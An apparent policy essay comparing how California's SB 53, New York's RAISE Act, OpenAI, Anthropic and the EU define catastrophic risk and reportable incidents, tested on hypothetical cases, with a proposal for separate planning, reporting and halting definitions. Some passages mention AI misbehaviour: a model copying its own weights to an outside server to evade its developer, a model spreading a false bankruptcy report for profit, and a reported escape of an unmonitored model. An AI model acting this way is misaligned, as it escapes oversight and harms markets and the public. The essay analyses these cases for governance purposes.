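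The state could argue that the hospitals had lost control of the model. Loss of control that causes even one injury is a separate kind of critical safety incident. The legislature did not define "loss of control," but it would be hard to justify applying the phrase to a model that is doing its assigned job badly.

OpenAI's definition has no time limit, so at 300 deaths a year the total would reach 2,100 after seven years, enough to count as "thousands". OpenAI would probably still not track the danger closely, because its criteria require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, and a hospital can switch the model off.

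The EU's definition of "systemic risk" requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. One could argue that this risk is not, because weaker models make more prescribing errors, or that it is, because hospitals would not have trusted a weaker model with this work. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text is unclear about which kind of connection it requires.

The deaths clearly count as serious incidents, and the developer again has 10 days to report. But they would be hard to recognize. If 150 hospitals use the model, 300 deaths in a year average two per hospital, and each might look like an ordinary mistake by a tired doctor. The 10 days start only when the developer has a reasonable suspicion about its model, which might never happen.

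### The market crash

California's SB 53 explicitly excludes lost share value ("loss of value of equity") from the property losses it counts, and so does the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California repeats the rule in the chapter on whistleblowers. Without this exclusion, the developer would find it harder to argue that the $200 billion loss doesn't count, because shares are intangible property, which both laws cover, and the loss is 200 times the threshold.

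Without the exclusion, much of the same loss could be counted twice. If an attack destroys $600 million of a company's equipment, the company's market value may also fall by $600 million, and adding the two would give $1.2 billion and cross the threshold. Share prices also move a lot for harmless reasons. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

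The exclusion covers only equity. If the crash also took $3 billion off the price of corporate bonds, the exclusion would not apply to that drop. Legislators had no need to exclude equity unless they thought a fall in its value might otherwise count as a loss, which suggests that a fall in bond prices might count. The state would still have to show that the model committed one of the listed acts. Ordinary selling is not on the list, but "theft by false pretense" might cover a model that falsely reported a bankruptcy and profited from the panic.

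OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in "economic damage" arguably starts at $200 billion, but OpenAI does not define economic damage, so it is unclear whether a fall in share prices counts. In May 2010, partly because of automated trading, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and recovered most of it the same afternoon. People who sold at the bottom lost heavily, but the economy as a whole lost very little. Even if the crash counted, OpenAI would have no clear duty to act, since none of the three capabilities it tracks concerns trading.

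OpenAI's document for regulators refers to $1 billion of "property damages or losses" without repeating the exclusion for shares, but it also adopts California's definition, so the exclusion should still apply.

The crash is easier to classify under Anthropic's definition. The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so a $200 billion loss is less than 0.2% of the total and does not destabilise any global system. In the EU, a developer could cite the 2010 crash as proof that such crashes are not specific to advanced models. It is also unclear whether lost share value counts as "serious harm to property", because the EU's definition has no rule like the American one.

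### The stolen weights

In California and New York, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it "results in death or bodily injury." California's SB 53 does require the developer to publish how it protects its unreleased weights from theft. The Attorney General could sue if the developer broke a security promise in its framework, but nobody has to tell the Attorney General about the theft.

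The answer might change if the model copied *itself* to an outside server. It would then be evading its developer's control. If the weights were worth more than $1 billion, the state could argue that the developer had lost that much property, though the developer would reply that it still had the original.

The theft is not severe harm in OpenAI's sense or a catastrophe in Anthropic's, because it has not yet caused great harm. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits better because it also covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and a thief can remove the model's safeguards and sell copies to criminals. But the theft is a cause of other risks and not one of the four named ones, so it is unclear whether it counts as a systemic risk. It is also unclear whether the theft is a serious incident, because the Code requires companies to report a theft of weights within five days, but the Act's list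 of serious incidents does not include it.

### The changed election

The election interference killed nobody and damaged no property, so it does not meet California's or New York's definition of catastrophe. It is not severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* either, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists election interference among its systemic risks.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring users after release. If OpenAI catches the group, it can close the accounts, but the *Preparedness Framework* gives it no reason to delay releasing a model that is unusually good at running such campaigns.

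The important word in Anthropic's definition is "global". A changed result in a small country would probably not destabilise any global system, but one in a country with nuclear weapons might. Anthropic gives no further guidance.

In the EU, harmful manipulation is one of the four named risks, so the developer must test for it before release. The developer probably has to report the changed election only if the campaign broke a duty that protects fundamental rights.

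### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Number or description | Can the harm build up over time? | Required link to the model | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Number | No | The developer's work "materially contributes" | A court |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Number | Yes, but OpenAI tracks only sudden or irreparable harm | None in the definition itself | OpenAI's board |
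| Anthropic, catastrophic risk | Description | Apparently | None stated | No outside body |
| EU, systemic risk | Description | Yes | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | The Commission, then a court |
| EU, serious incident | Description, and one death is enough | Rarely matters | Leads to the harm "directly or indirectly" | The Commission, then a court |

Definitions without numbers can be narrow or wide. Anthropic's may be the narrowest of all, and the EU's are the widest. Numbers mainly make it easier to predict which incidents a definition covers. Six of the eight "unclear" entries in the first table are in the EU's columns.

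The required link between the model and the harm affects these five cases less than the amount and kind of harm, but it could matter a great deal in court. In the hospital case, the doctor who signed the prescription also contributed to each death. The wording "directly or indirectly" easily covers the model's part, but under "materially contributes", the parties could argue about how much the doctor should have noticed. New York's act expressly allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

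All the definitions leave the developer to decide first whether an incident qualifies, but the reporting deadlines differ. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that spends a month debating whether its model contributed to an incident could miss New York's deadline and still meet California's.

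### Trying three definitions

One possible repair is to stop asking a single definition to do several jobs. California already defines "critical safety incident" separately from "catastrophic risk", but two of the four kinds of incident refer back to the wider term. A cleaner separation might look like this:

- For planning, a company considers any serious harm its model could plausibly cause or contribute to, with no minimum number of victims.
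- For reporting, it tells the government about specific events: a death or serious injury that it reasonably suspects its model contributed to, a theft of a frontier model's weights, a model's break-in to an outside system, or a covert election campaign that it detects.
- For halting, it stops developing or offering a model that can help a novice make a weapon of mass casualties, or attack well-defended systems without guidance, until its safeguards and security are good enough to prevent this.

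| Incident | Plan for it? | Report it? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | Yes | Yes | Probably, until the company fixes the safeguards that failed |
| Hospital errors | Yes | Yes | No, though hospitals should stop using the model |
| Market crash | Yes | No | No |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the model has a dangerous capability |
| Changed election | Yes | Yes, once the company finds out | No |

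These answers seem more sensible than those in the first table, but the definition was written with the five incidents in mind, so it should do well on them. The answer for the market crash is the weakest. Only the developer may know that agents at 40 different firms were running on the same model, and financial regulators would need that fact most, even though a report from the developer may look unnecessary because regulators can see the trades.

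Parts of this separation already exist. OpenAI's internal incident response plan uses its own definitions, "optimized for operational decision-making", and staff check afterwards whether an event also meets a legal test. New York could introduce part of the separation without new legislation, because its new office may be able to add reporting requirements by rule, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 2028 the office can also recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

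OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows that a company can halt work even when its model has not hurt anyone. OpenAI acted partly on "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

### What the repair would cost

Reporting every suspected death could produce a lot of reports. Suppose 500 million people use a model and half a percent of them die in a year. That is 2.5 million deaths, nearly all unrelated to AI. If one in 10,000 of those deaths raises a reasonable suspicion, the developer files 250 reports a year, or about five a week. An office could read that many, but at one in 100 it would receive 25,000 a year. The government would need to publish examples of what counts as a reasonable suspicion, and companies would dispute them.

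Three definitions in each jurisdiction would also be hard to follow, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU could end up with 12 between them. California and New York partly solve this for reporting by letting officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. One good federal definition could then replace two state ones, although New York would still require a copy of each report.

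With separate definitions for reporting and halting, a company could also report ten break-ins by the same model and carry on. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A halting rule based on capability fails in the same way when the estimate is wrong. A reported incident should therefore force the company to assess the model again, although this makes the system more complicated.

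Halting is expensive, so companies would fight hardest over the definition that triggers it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, so a training run that needed 100 days would take about 120 on the same chips. If reporting had a separate definition, companies worried about such costs should have less reason to oppose a broad one. The effect may be small, though, because legislators narrowed SB 53's reporting rules to satisfy opponents even though the law has no general duty to halt.

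One alternative needs no definition of when to halt. In September, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would have to justify continuing whatever the model could do, instead of stopping only when a model met a description. This avoids arguments about whether a system is "hardened" or whether help given to a novice is "meaningful". But it applies to harmless models too, and someone still has to judge whether the documentation is good enough. If that person works for the developer, the company is interpreting its own standard of proof, just as it would have interpreted its own definition.
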